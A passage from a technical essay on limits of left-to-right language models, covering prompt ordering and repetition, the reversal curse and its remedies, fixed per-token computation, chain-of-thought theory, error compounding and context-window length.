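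The researchers then gave the same tests to models with other designs. In an encoder-decoder model, one part reads the whole prompt with bidirectional attention and another writes the answer from left to right. An encoder-only model such as BERT has only the reading part and answers by filling in a blank.

| Design | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 left-to-right transformers | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
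| FalconMamba-7B, left to right without attention | 72.2 | 54.0 | 18.2 |
| Flan-T5, encoder-decoder, four sizes | 68.0 | 65.7 | 2.3 |
| Six encoder-only models | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Dream-7B, diffusion language model | 77.6 | 78.0 | −0.4 |

The encoder-only models scored below the 25% that guessing gives, so they had no ability to lose, and their result is not evidence for either side. Flan-T5 and Dream are much better controls because both could do the tests and both can use text on either side when they read. Neither lost much when the passage came last. FalconMamba has no attention, so it has no causal mask, but it processes text strictly from left to right and lost even more than the transformers. The cause is therefore one-way reading itself, and a causal mask is only one way to impose it.

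Three interventions on the left-to-right transformers support this explanation. In the first, Ok and Lee kept the passage first but blocked attention from the options to it. Average accuracy fell by 26.8 points, to 42.5%, which shows that the models normally rely on that connection. But the drop exaggerates the effect of word order, because the models scored 54.5% when the passage came last. Some of the Qwen models dropped to chance even on SciQ, where they can answer most questions without the passage. Cutting a connection that a network has always had probably disrupts more than the flow of information from the passage.

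They also copied the options' vectors from a run with the passage first into a run with the passage last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average, though the effect ranged from a gain of 16.6 points to a loss of 5.6. Repeating the options raised accuracy by 8.2 points, closing more than half of the gap, and required no access to the network's internals.

Chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, reduced the gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points. In these small models, the gap narrowed only because accuracy fell more with the passage first than with the passage last, where it dropped from 54.5% to 50.6%. The researchers scored written answers differently, so the two sets of percentages are not strictly comparable, but they don't show that reasoning recovered any of the lost answers.

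The result is clearer for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger commercial model. Without chain of thought, it scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with the passage last. With chain of thought, it scored 92.9% and 90.9%, and the gap fell from 11.8 points to 2.0.

Some details don't fit this explanation as well. The gap was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A and 9.9 when it was option D. The mask hides a later passage from all four options equally, so it cannot explain this difference by itself, but a tendency to choose the last option when unsure might. The researchers also found larger gaps on tests with longer passages, but the middle-school RACE questions had a larger gap than the high-school ones despite their shorter passages.

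In another experiment, putting the passage after the question made answers less accurate, but the models still got most of the benefit of having it. Ten models wrote free-form answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Their overlap with the reference answers was 61.2 out of 100 with the passage before the question, 49.5 with it after, and 17.3 with no passage.

The four sizes of Qwen2.5 show whether scale removes the problem. These are the base models' scores on high-school RACE:

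| Parameters | Passage first | Passage last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 51.4 | 41.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.3 | 53.4 |
| 3 billion | 82.4 | 57.0 |
| 7 billion | 87.7 | 64.7 |

Larger models did better in both orders, but the gap was 23 to 25 points at every size except the smallest. The largest model scored 12 points lower with the passage last than a model about a fifth of its size did with the passage first. Scale can compensate for an unfavourable order, but on this test changing the prompt takes far less compute.

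### Reading the prompt twice

A user who doesn't know the best order can give the model the whole prompt twice. If the prompt has n tokens, token i of the second copy is at position n + i and can attend to all n tokens of the first copy, including those that come later in the prompt than token i. The second copy of "bank" can therefore use the word "steep", even though the mask is unchanged.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repeating the prompt on seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were instructed not to reason before answering. Repetition improved results by a statistically significant amount in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened none. At the paper's threshold, chance alone would have produced about seven significant results, split between gains and losses.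 Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help, so the benefit came from the repeated content.

The gains were larger when the options came before the question, as the explanation based on the mask predicts. The largest gain came on a task designed to show the effect, in which the model read a list of 50 names and then a request for the 25th. In the first copy, the model reads the names without information about which position matters, but in the second it reads every name after the request. Accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. Adding a third copy often improved results much further on this task and a similar one.

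When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the request made little difference, with five gains, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues observe that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason often learn to restate parts of the request themselves. Such a model already processes those parts twice, but it has to generate more text to do so.

Repeating only part of a prompt may not help. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), Sagi Shaier repeated just the question on three question-answering tests and found neither a gain nor a loss. This is compatible with the other results, because when the question comes after the passage, its tokens already have access to the whole passage and a second copy adds no new information. Repeating the options helped Ok and Lee's models because the first copy came too early in the prompt.

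The extra work is mainly in reading the prompt. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the work, and it doubles the memory needed for the stored vectors. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces both by repeating only the tokens the model found hardest to predict, on the theory that it can recover the others from their surroundings. Across eight tests, this kept most of the benefit with 59% of the memory and 79% of the computation that full repetition uses while reading the prompt. For commercial models, the added delay was usually too small to measure. A GPT-3 user would have had to fit everything into about half of the model's 2,048-token window.

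Models may also make better use of a second copy if they have trained with one. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) studies tasks in which a model labels each word of a text, so the vector for every word matters. It reports that models need fine-tuning to take full advantage of repetition, and that earlier work missed this because it tested only models without such training.

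### A cost more than a limit

The evidence suggests that one-way reading makes some abilities harder to achieve, but not impossible. The mask restricts where a model can store its intermediate results, but the position that produces the answer can still attend to the whole prompt. Left-to-right models have since scored above chance on WiC and close to the best fine-tuned systems of 2020 on RACE, and they can fill in blanks almost as well as bidirectional models by scoring each candidate.

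How much one-directional reading harms performance depends on the task. It does no harm in ordinary continuation of text, for which the GPT type was the best design. When a question comes before its passage, the loss can outweigh a fivefold difference in model size, but a user can avoid most of it by rearranging or repeating the prompt, and GPT-3-style scaling allows both. The commenter on hippke's post was therefore right that the lack of bidirectionality is a real weakness of GPT-3, but wrong to rank it first among the reasons a larger version would fall short of an oracle.

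The experiments mostly cover exam questions and short passages, and a second reading gives the model only one chance to revise its first. A problem that requires rereading a long text many times might need many copies of the text, or written reasoning instead. These remedies require the relevant text to be in the prompt, so they do not help a model that learned a fact in one direction during training and has to recall it in the other.

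## Recalling facts in the reverse order

Most questions to an oracle would come without a text that contains the answer, so the model would have to answer from its parameters. The order in which the training text stated the parts of a fact then matters a great deal. After training on sentences of the form "A is B", a model can usually give B when asked about A, but often fails to give A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*.

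The failure comes from what training stores, not from an inability to reason about a text. When the researchers put the sentence into the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size they tested reversed it correctly at least 96% of the time. The causal mask does no harm here, because the question follows the sentence.

### What next-token training rewards

Take an invented fact, that Hawthorne composed *Melodies*, and treat the sentence as three tokens. Its total loss is

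−ln p(Hawthorne) − ln p(composed | Hawthorne) − ln p(Melodies | Hawthorne composed)

The third term rewards the model for predicting "Melodies" after "Hawthorne". The model predicts "Hawthorne" only in the first term, where no text precedes it. Answering "Who composed *Melodies*?" depends on the probability of "Hawthorne" after "Melodies", which no term contains.

Training could still raise that probability indirectly, if changing the parameters to improve recall in one direction also improved it in the other. Berglund and colleagues sketch a reason it might not. Each update may add information about the piece to the network's representation of the composer. It would make sense to also add information about the composer to the representation of the piece, but the update depends only on the prediction being trained.

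*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with a single attention layer doesn't learn to predict A from B when it is trained on the sequence AB. The network stores a number, Y(B, A), for how strongly the token A supports B as the answer. Training on AB raises Y(B, A) and lowers the support that A gives to every other token. It doesn't change the support that B gives to any token, because the network never predicts from text containing B. If all these numbers start at zero, the probability of B after A approaches one, while the probability of A after B stays at exactly one divided by the size of the vocabulary. The proof doesn't cover real networks, which have many layers and use the same parameters for many facts.

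The forward probabilities do contain the missing answer, by Bayes' rule:

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / Σ P(B | A′) × P(A′)

where the sum runs over all candidates A′. A user with a list of 30 composers could ask the model what each one wrote and see which answer was *Melodies*. As with filling in a blank, somebody must supply the candidates.

### Invented people and real celebrities

To control what the model had read, Berglund and colleagues invented people, such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts with the name first and 30 with the description first, each in 30 wordings. For 30 more people, the training text gave both orders, so that the model could learn that these facts are reversible. The researchers then used new wordings to ask about the facts that the model had seen in only one order. The table shows the percentage of exactly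 correct answers from the 175-billion-parameter model.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

Larger models were no better at recalling facts in reverse order. The researchers tested four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, a 500-fold range, with three training runs at each size. None of the twelve runs produced a model that gave the correct name a significantly higher probability than a random name from the same set. This is stronger evidence against scaling than flat accuracy alone, because the underlying probabilities can improve gradually while accuracy stays flat. The smallest model still scored zero in reverse after the researchers enlarged the training set to 40,000 documents.

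Because fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences differs from learning facts from the web, the researchers also tested GPT-4's knowledge of real people. They asked it for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of the parents, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent and asked for a child, it succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son.

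The celebrity result is less conclusive than the first experiment. Nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order GPT-4's training data stated these facts, and the test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in one direction. OpenAI may also have trained it to withhold information about private individuals. Such training can't fully explain the result, because Meta's Llama-1 base models, which didn't have it, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

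Newer small models have the same defect. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5, a reasoning-oriented model with 4 billion parameters, on facts about parents and children in one order. It correctly answered 99% to 100% of questions asked in that order and 1% to 3% of those asked in the reverse order. The test allowed at most 32 tokens per answer, which left the model little room to list candidates and check them. A large commercial model with time to reason, or with a search engine, might therefore do better, though a search engine would not fix the defect itself.

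### Why more text does not remove it

Common facts appear in both orders, which hides the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the problem would remain even after training on the entire internet because of Zipf's law, the observation that a few items in a large collection of text account for most of the mentions, while many others appear only once or twice.

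Suppose that one mention in ten puts a fact in its less usual order. The chance that n independent mentions all use the usual order is 0.9ⁿ. This is about 0.003% for a fact with 100 mentions, 59% for a fact with five, and 90% for a fact with one. Doubling the amount of text makes some rare facts more common, but it also brings in new facts, many of which appear only once. More text therefore helps with any given fact, but there will always be some facts that never appear in the less usual order. Rare facts matter more for an oracle than for most systems, since people can look up the common ones themselves.

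Language models can fail to recall even famous texts in reverse order. In March 2024, Golovneva and colleagues gave GPT-4 a line of the American national anthem and it correctly supplied the next one. When they asked for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it gave the wrong line.

### Training on reversed text

One remedy is to train on every document twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts from left to right, and treats the backward text much like a second language. Reversing a sentence that names Tom Cruise and then his mother puts her name first, so the model is also trained to predict his name after hers.

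Reversing text word by word also turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which the model then has to convert back. In an artificial task with names made of five code words, models trained this way answered only 2% of reversed questions correctly. Keeping each name in its normal order and reversing everything around it raised the score to 100%, compared with zero for ordinary training.

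A harder test used biographies of 100,000 invented people, each starting with the person's name. Given six details from a biography, a model with ordinary training never produced the full name, while one trained with name-preserving reversal produced it 99% of the time. Given only the date of birth, neither model ever produced the name. In a reversed biography the name comes after all the other details, and the researchers think the model links it to the combination of details rather than to each one. Reversing the text adds only one more order, and a question may require an order that neither version contains.

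Reverse training improved recall of real facts only modestly. Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and asked them to name celebrities, given the names of their parents. With ten attempts per question, the reverse-trained model scored 10.4%, compared with 3.9% for an ordinary model trained with the same compute. The low scores partly reflect the models' small size, since the ordinary model also scored only 3.9% on the easier task of naming a celebrity's parents.

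### Masked and diffusion training

Diffusion language models can also learn both directions from the original text, because their training hides words in random places. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters and no causal mask. For each training passage, the procedure picks a fraction t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and trains the network to predict all the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To write, LLaDA starts with an all-blank answer, fills in every blank, blanks out the tokens it predicted with the lowest probability, and repeats.

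The procedure sometimes hides "Hawthorne" and leaves "Melodies" visible, so the model is also trained to predict the earlier word from the later one, which next-token training leaves out. Nie and colleagues report that LLaDA performed consistently in both directions and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at completing poems in reverse.

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion and autoregressive models on facts in one order, then tested them in both orders. The diffusion models were LLaDA and Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had converted from an autoregressive one. T-REx is a collection of facts on many subjects. Each cell gives the percentage correct in the trained order and then in reverse, with a range for the two diffusion models.

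| Facts in training | Qwen-2.5 7B (autoregressive) | LLaDA and Dream (diffusion) |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 89.9 / 0.5 | 62–77 / 48–50 |
| Child, then parent | 89.0 / 1.4 | 83–88 / 44–54 |
| T-REx | 89.8 / 2.3 | 83–92 / 35–82 |

The diffusion models were much better at recalling facts in reverse, but still far from equally good in both directions. They also tended to learn the parent–child facts less well in the trained order.

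Their success needs explaining because hiding the composer teaches the network to fill a blank before "Melodies", while the reversed question puts the blank after it. Jeon and colleagues attribute this transfer to how modern networks represent position. In their one-layer model, "Melodies" contributes α × Y(Hawthorne, Melodies) to the score for "Hawthorne". The attention weight α depends on the two tokens' positions, but the stored number Y does not, so the network can use what it learned on one side of the word when the blank is on the other.

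They tested this by changing only the position method in a one-layer diffusion model. On ten-token sequences, accuracy in reverse was 11.5% when the network added position directly to each token's vector. Rotary encoding, the most common method in current large models, affects only attention and reached 43.1%. ALiBi, which only adjusts attention by distance, reached 99.8%. An autoregressive model of similar size scored zero. Order carries no meaning in these toy sequences, so the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show that ALiBi is better for real text.

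### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions might have learned the fact as a single relation or as two separate associations. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tried to find out which. They trained models on sets of facts, most of which appeared in both orders, and tested the reverse of those that had appeared in only one. Some were BERT-type models with masked training. Others kept the causal mask but were trained on each sentence with blanks in it, followed by the full sentence. For example, such a model might read "___ composed *Melodies*" and then have to predict "Hawthorne composed *Melodies*", so the piece comes before the composer without any change to the architecture.

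In another run, the researchers never hid the source, the entity that comes first in the trained sentence and is the answer to the reversed question. The table shows the percentage of reversed questions each model answered correctly.

| Test | BERT type | Left-to-right, with blanked copy | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up entities, trained from scratch | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Comparisons of nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
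| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Access to both sides of a word was therefore not enough. The models succeeded only if training had sometimes made them predict the source.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal states when asked about a fact in each direction. The states were far apart, whereas a fact stored once for use in both directions should produce states that resemble each other more than those for unrelated facts. A linear classifier could not reliably pick out the step from a fact to its reverse among steps to other facts. These results suggest that the models store a separate entry for each direction, but they don't prove it, because the analysis averaged over 20 facts and a linear classifier would miss a more complicated link.

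The one-layer theory supports the same conclusion. It describes storage as shared in the sense that the support "Melodies" gives to "Hawthorne" is the same wherever the two words appear. The support "Hawthorne" gives to "Melodies" is a different number, which training has to set separately. On this account, masked training makes reverse recall work by practising both lookups, so the model still has to learn each direction separately.

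### The identity bridge

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that never trains the model on the fact in reverse. It adds sentences to the training data that seem to contain no information. Along with the fact that Alice's husband is Bob, the model learns that the name of Bob is Bob and that the wife of Alice's husband is Alice. It is then tested on who Bob's wife is.

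The proof again concerns a one-layer network. Among all the parameter settings that fit the data, gradual training tends towards one whose stored table has a small nuclear norm, a measure of complexity that is low when the rows of a table resemble each other. A simplified version for one couple has four entries. The fact sets the support that Alice gives to Bob at 1, and the bridge sets the support that each name gives to itself at 1. Nothing in the data sets x, the support that Bob gives to Alice. The nuclear norm is

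- 1 + |x| without the bridge, which is smallest at x = 0;
- √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|) with the bridge, which is smallest at x = 1.

So the simplest table that fits the fact and the bridge also contains the reverse.

Ma and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. The model answered about 50% of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none after training on the facts alone. The result depended heavily on details. With the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice", the method did not work at all, and the model often answered that Bob's wife was Bob. Accuracy was near 100% when each "name" was a one-token number, but only 10% for names of three tokens. It also fell from 55% to 12% when the researchers halved weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small.

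The experiment nevertheless disproves the claim that an autoregressive model must see a fact in both directions to recall it in both. It also qualifies the finding about prediction targets, because Alice is a target in the bridge sentence, but the model predicts her name from "Alice's husband" and never from "Bob". The bridge leaves the causal mask in place, as do reversed text and blanked copies. The reversal curse thus comes from next-token training on text in its usual order, and developers can reduce it without giving up the GPT architecture.

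### Whether diffusion models scale as well

The commenter on hippke's post wanted bidirectionality, and diffusion training provides it fully. Switching to it would not be worthwhile if such models gained much less from additional compute. For a passage of n tokens, a left-to-right model learns one prediction per token. A masked model may have to predict each token from any subset of the others, which makes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible prediction tasks, or 5,120 for ten tokens. This is harder to learn, and in the matched comparison by Artetxe and colleagues, the GPT-type model was the best at predicting the next token.

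Nie and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, based on runs of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, that diffusion models need 16 times as much compute as autoregressive ones to reach the same likelihood. A constant factor would delay progress without stopping it. Nie and colleagues object that diffusion training optimises only a bound on the likelihood, so the likelihoods of the two kinds of model are not directly comparable.

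LLaDA's developers trained it and autoregressive baselines on the same data, with up to 10²³ FLOP, and compared their test scores at equal compute. Overall results were similar on six tests. LLaDA improved faster on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and lagged on everyday physics, though the gap narrowed with scale. The results are encouraging, but the larger models differed slightly in size, and the developers fitted no scaling curves because of outliers. The comparison also stops at about a third of GPT-3's compute.

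The full LLaDA model trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and scored 65.9% on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 65.4% after training on 15 trillion. On BBH, the hard subset of BIG-Bench, Llama 3 scored 57.6% and LLaDA 49.8%. The two models trained on different text, and data quality matters a great deal, so these results don't show that diffusion needs only a sixth of the data. Llama 2 7B, for example, scored only 45.9% on MMLU after 2 trillion tokens.

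Masked training may have an advantage when text is scarce, because each pass over a document hides different words for the model to predict. Reversed text offers a similar benefit. In the celebrity test of Golovneva and colleagues, adding backward copies of the same documents raised the score for naming parents from 2.7% to 3.8%. But the ordinary model with equal compute scored 3.9%, so in the forward direction the copies only made up for a lack of text.

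The largest of these diffusion models provides little evidence about scaling from scratch, because it was converted from an autoregressive model. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) treated the original 100-billion-parameter model as a diffusion model that fills in one token at a time, and enlarged the block it fills in together step by step to 4,096 tokens. After training at that size for a long time, they shrank the blocks again, for instance to 32 tokens, because small blocks make writing faster. The finished model uses the tokens on both sides of a gap within each block, but writes the blocks from left to right. Much of its knowledge came from next-token training, and Bie and colleagues write that diffusion models trained from scratch still lag behind the best autoregressive ones, which they attribute largely to less data and less mature engineering.

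### What it would cost an oracle

Many of the most useful questions involve finding a name from a description, but reference works are organized by name. A medical text lists the symptoms of a rare disease under its name, but a doctor starts with the symptoms. A chemist may want a compound with a certain property, but the literature lists properties under each compound. An oracle with the reversal curse could describe the disease perfectly when given its name and still fail to suggest it when given the symptoms.

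Such an oracle would fail the criterion of reliability, because its answer would depend on which part of the fact the user started from. The user could not count on a warning either, since if a model gives the right name no more probability than a random one, nothing then indicates that the model has stored the answer. A doctor who already suspects a disease can get the stored description by naming it, but the doctor who most needs an oracle does not know which disease to name.

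## Fixed computation, limited context and word-piece input

GPT-3 can have every fact needed to answer a question and still get it wrong. It does the same amount of computation to produce each token, however hard the question is. It takes in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, and it reads pieces of words instead of letters. The effects of all three limits are visible in the scores that Brown and colleagues published.

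### The same work for every token

The largest GPT-3 sends each token through its 96 layers once and then predicts the next token. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps the model can perform before making that prediction. A longer prompt adds computation, but the model does it in parallel. If the answer is the single token "yes", the model therefore performs the same number of sequential steps for a child's riddle as for an open problem in mathematics.

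GPT-3 struggled even with two-step problems. Given examples in its prompt, it added two-digit numbers perfectly, but it solved only 21.3% of one-digit problems such as 6 + (4 × 8), where it had to multiply before adding.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) formalized this restriction in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proving that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for inputs of any length. Each gate tests whether at least (or at most) a certain number of its inputs are 1, and the number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length of the input, for instance as its square. These circuits can count and add because they perform many operations in parallel, but most theorists believe that they cannot carry out an arbitrarily long series of steps in which each depends on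 the one before.

The theorem has conditions that matter for GPT-3:

- The numbers inside the network have limited precision, with a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Real transformers use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so this is a mild assumption.
- The result concerns exact answers on inputs of unlimited length. A transformer may still solve short cases of a problem outside TC0.
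- Nobody has proved that the harder problems really lie outside TC0, though it is a standard conjecture.
- The transformer doesn't read its own output before it answers.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought put them in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal attribute this limit to the way transformers process all positions of a text in parallel, which also makes them efficient to train at large scale. They suggest that any design equally suited to parallel hardware would have a similar weakness.

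### Five people changing rooms

Suppose that Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eve are in rooms 1 to 5. If Ann and Ben swap rooms and then Ben and Cal do, Ann ends up in room 2, Ben in room 3 and Cal in room 1. If the same swaps happen in the opposite order, Ann ends up in room 3, Ben in room 1 and Cal in room 2. Counting how often each pair swapped is therefore not enough to work out who is where. Someone following along has to remember only the current arrangement, which is one of 120 possible ones, and update it after every swap.

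If the usual conjecture holds, this easy task lies outside TC0 for series of unlimited length. Five is the smallest number of people for which this is true, because mathematicians know fixed-depth shortcuts for four or fewer. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that any task in the same family can be converted into tracking rearrangements of five objects. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) finds the same structure in following chess moves, working out what a program does and tracking the entities in a text.

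### Why depth helps more than width

A network doesn't have to process the swaps one at a time. It can merge neighbouring swaps into joint rearrangements, then merge those in pairs, and so on. Eight swaps become four rearrangements, then two, then one, which takes three rounds. A thousand swaps take ten. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that for an input of n tokens it is enough to have

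4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

where the brackets mean rounding up. An input that fills GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens needs 49 layers, and GPT-3 has 96. So the TC0 theorem doesn't stop an idealised transformer of GPT-3's depth from following any series of swaps that fits in the window. When GPT-3 fails on a two-step sum, the likelier reason is that next-token training never taught it the procedure.

A wider layer can merge more pairs at once but adds no rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input. They also trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and recorded the length up to which the best model of each shape stayed at least 95% accurate. Two formulas fit the results well:

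- layers = 4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8, for networks of width 512;
- length = 7.2 × log₂(width) − 41.7, for networks with six layers.

Adding about five layers doubles the number of items a model can handle, whereas doubling the width adds only about seven. By these formulas, a 24-layer network can handle about 310 items. A six-layer network would need a width of about 7 × 10¹⁴ to do the same, while GPT-3's width is 12,288. The experiment tested widths only up to 1,024, so this is a wild extrapolation, but it shows that width is a poor substitute for depth.

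The largest GPT-3 has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest but only eight times as many layers. Adding layers also doesn't help with every problem. If certain conjectures hold, even a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length could not solve systems of linear equations of every size.

### Writing out the steps

A model can get around its fixed depth by writing. It notes the arrangement after the first swap, reads that line back, applies the second swap, and continues. Every new token brings another pass through all the layers, and each pass can start from the results of the last one. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of n tokens:

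- If the number of written steps grows as log n, it adds little or nothing.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed set of states, including the swaps.
- If it may grow as any power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, have since proved that the gains continue. Write CoT(r(n)) for the problems that transformers can solve with a number of steps proportional to r(n). Then for any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε above zero,

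CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol means that the right-hand class contains every problem in the left-hand class and at least one more. For instance, allowing n^1.01 steps lets a transformer solve some problem that no transformer can solve in a number of steps proportional to n. These theorems assume idealised attention and slightly altered normalisation. They prove only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them.

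Experiments with real models show that writing out intermediate steps can greatly improve accuracy. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, series of rearrangements of five items. Without visible reasoning, it got 3 of 100 two-event series right and typically repeated the latest event as if it were the result. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 right. Two events are far too few for the TC0 theorem to apply, so the failure was one of learning. Lee also warns against using the theorem to explain errors on finite inputs.

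Lee also tested ten larger models on 1,000 room swaps, giving each model five documents. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five by reasoning in text. Of the other seven models, two solved four documents, one solved one, and four solved none. Five documents are too few to rank the models, but the results show that the task is possible at this length.

GPT-3-style scaling allows better prompts, so it includes prompting a base model to write out its working, for instance by giving it a few worked examples that show the intermediate lines. However, Lee's results come from models that had been developed well beyond next-token prediction, so they show what a left-to-right transformer can do, but not how well a larger GPT-3 would have reasoned from a prompt. Qwen3.8-27B also wrote about 240 tokens per event on the longer series, which would have filled GPT-3's context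 window after eight events, though a terser format would have fit more. A different way of using the model therefore removed the limit of fixed computation, and scale contributed at most modestly, through extra layers.

### Whether errors compound

Long written reasoning invites another objection, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes to Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and a critic of language models. If each token has a probability e of being wrong, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability

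(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of an output with no errors is about 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. On this view, autoregressive models are bound to fail at long outputs. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) makes the related claim that the model itself cannot undo an early mistake.

The argument has some basis in how models learn. In training, GPT-3 always continued text written by people, but in use it continues its own text, including its mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured this effect in GPT-2-era models and found that errors accumulated as outputs grew longer. The average loss tracked the error per step almost perfectly but the accumulated error poorly, so a falling loss is weak evidence that a model has become better at long outputs.

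But the formula assumes that every token is equally risky and that any mistake ruins the text. *Beyond Exponential Decay* disputes both assumptions. Most tokens are easy to predict from context, and only a small share are critical to the argument. If five tokens in a hundred-token text are critical and each has a 1% error rate, the text is right about 95% of the time. Although a model cannot delete a token, it can write that the previous line was wrong and continue from a corrected one.

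Correction changes the long-run behaviour completely. Suppose that each step turns a correct state into a wrong one with probability e, and that the model repairs a wrong state with probability r at each later step. The share of steps at which it is in a correct state then settles at

r / (r + e)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, that is about 95%, however long the text. With r at zero, it falls toward zero as the text gets longer, as LeCun's formula predicts. So the dispute is about whether the model detects its mistakes, which depends on the task. A program that crashes or an equation whose sides don't match reveals an error, but a wrong room assignment looks just like a right one, so the model can find it only by redoing earlier steps.

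Lee's results fit this account, since accuracy fell on longer series, as one would expect where mistakes are hard to notice. Qwen3.8-27B got every intermediate state right in 23 of 25 series of 64 events, 6 of 8 with 128 events, and 1 of 4 with 256. Yet Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically wrote about 27,700 tokens for each of the 1,000-swap documents it solved. To have a 50% chance of finishing a text that long without a fatal error, a model must make fewer than one such error per 40,000 tokens, so the 1% error rate in the usual illustration is far too high.

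Errors can also spread without autoregressive writing. In another of Lee's tests, a small trained component read events from a language model's internal states, and an exact calculator combined them. The component misread one event, the 278th of 43,687, and the result was wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. Long chains of steps without checks are fragile whatever system carries them out. An oracle would need very low error rates or good checks to answer questions that require such chains, but writing one token at a time does not in itself limit what it could answer.

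### A longer window

GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 words, so its context window holds about 1,400 words. On the SuperGLUE tests, Brown and colleagues used up to 32 examples per task because more would not reliably fit. The score was still rising as they added examples, which suggests the window was limiting the model's score.

Later models have much longer context windows. Lee used a model with only 0.8 billion parameters and a window of 262,144 tokens. In the main run, the trained component correctly identified every event in all 299 texts, each with 43,687 events. Even a small model's internal states can therefore keep local details clear across a very long text. Long windows also make long reasoning possible. Sonnet's 27,700 tokens would have filled GPT-3's window more than thirteen times.

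Combining everything in a long text is harder. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models a row of identical items, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many there were. Models counted almost perfectly up to some length and then failed abruptly. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. From the oldest group of models to the newest, the median limit rose 1.6-fold, while the median context window grew about 80-fold.

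Dai and Fan tested counting in 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change was zero, although the median model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. They explain that a note such as "25 so far" is useless if nothing in the row marks where the 25th item was. Three of the models could follow chains of references, where each intermediate result has a name, that were up to several times as long as the rows in which they lost count.

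The TC0 theorem doesn't explain this, because threshold circuits can count. In six models whose internals the researchers could inspect, early layers still held a rough signal of the count beyond the limit, but that signal didn't reach the answer.

Rows of identical items are rare in practice, and the limit depends on details such as the separator. One leading model counted to 89 when commas separated the items, but only to 19 with section signs. The limit may still matter beyond counting, because Dai and Fan found that models with higher limits also tend to complete longer tasks in measurements by the research organisation METR, even after allowing for general ability. They don't claim that longer work requires counting.

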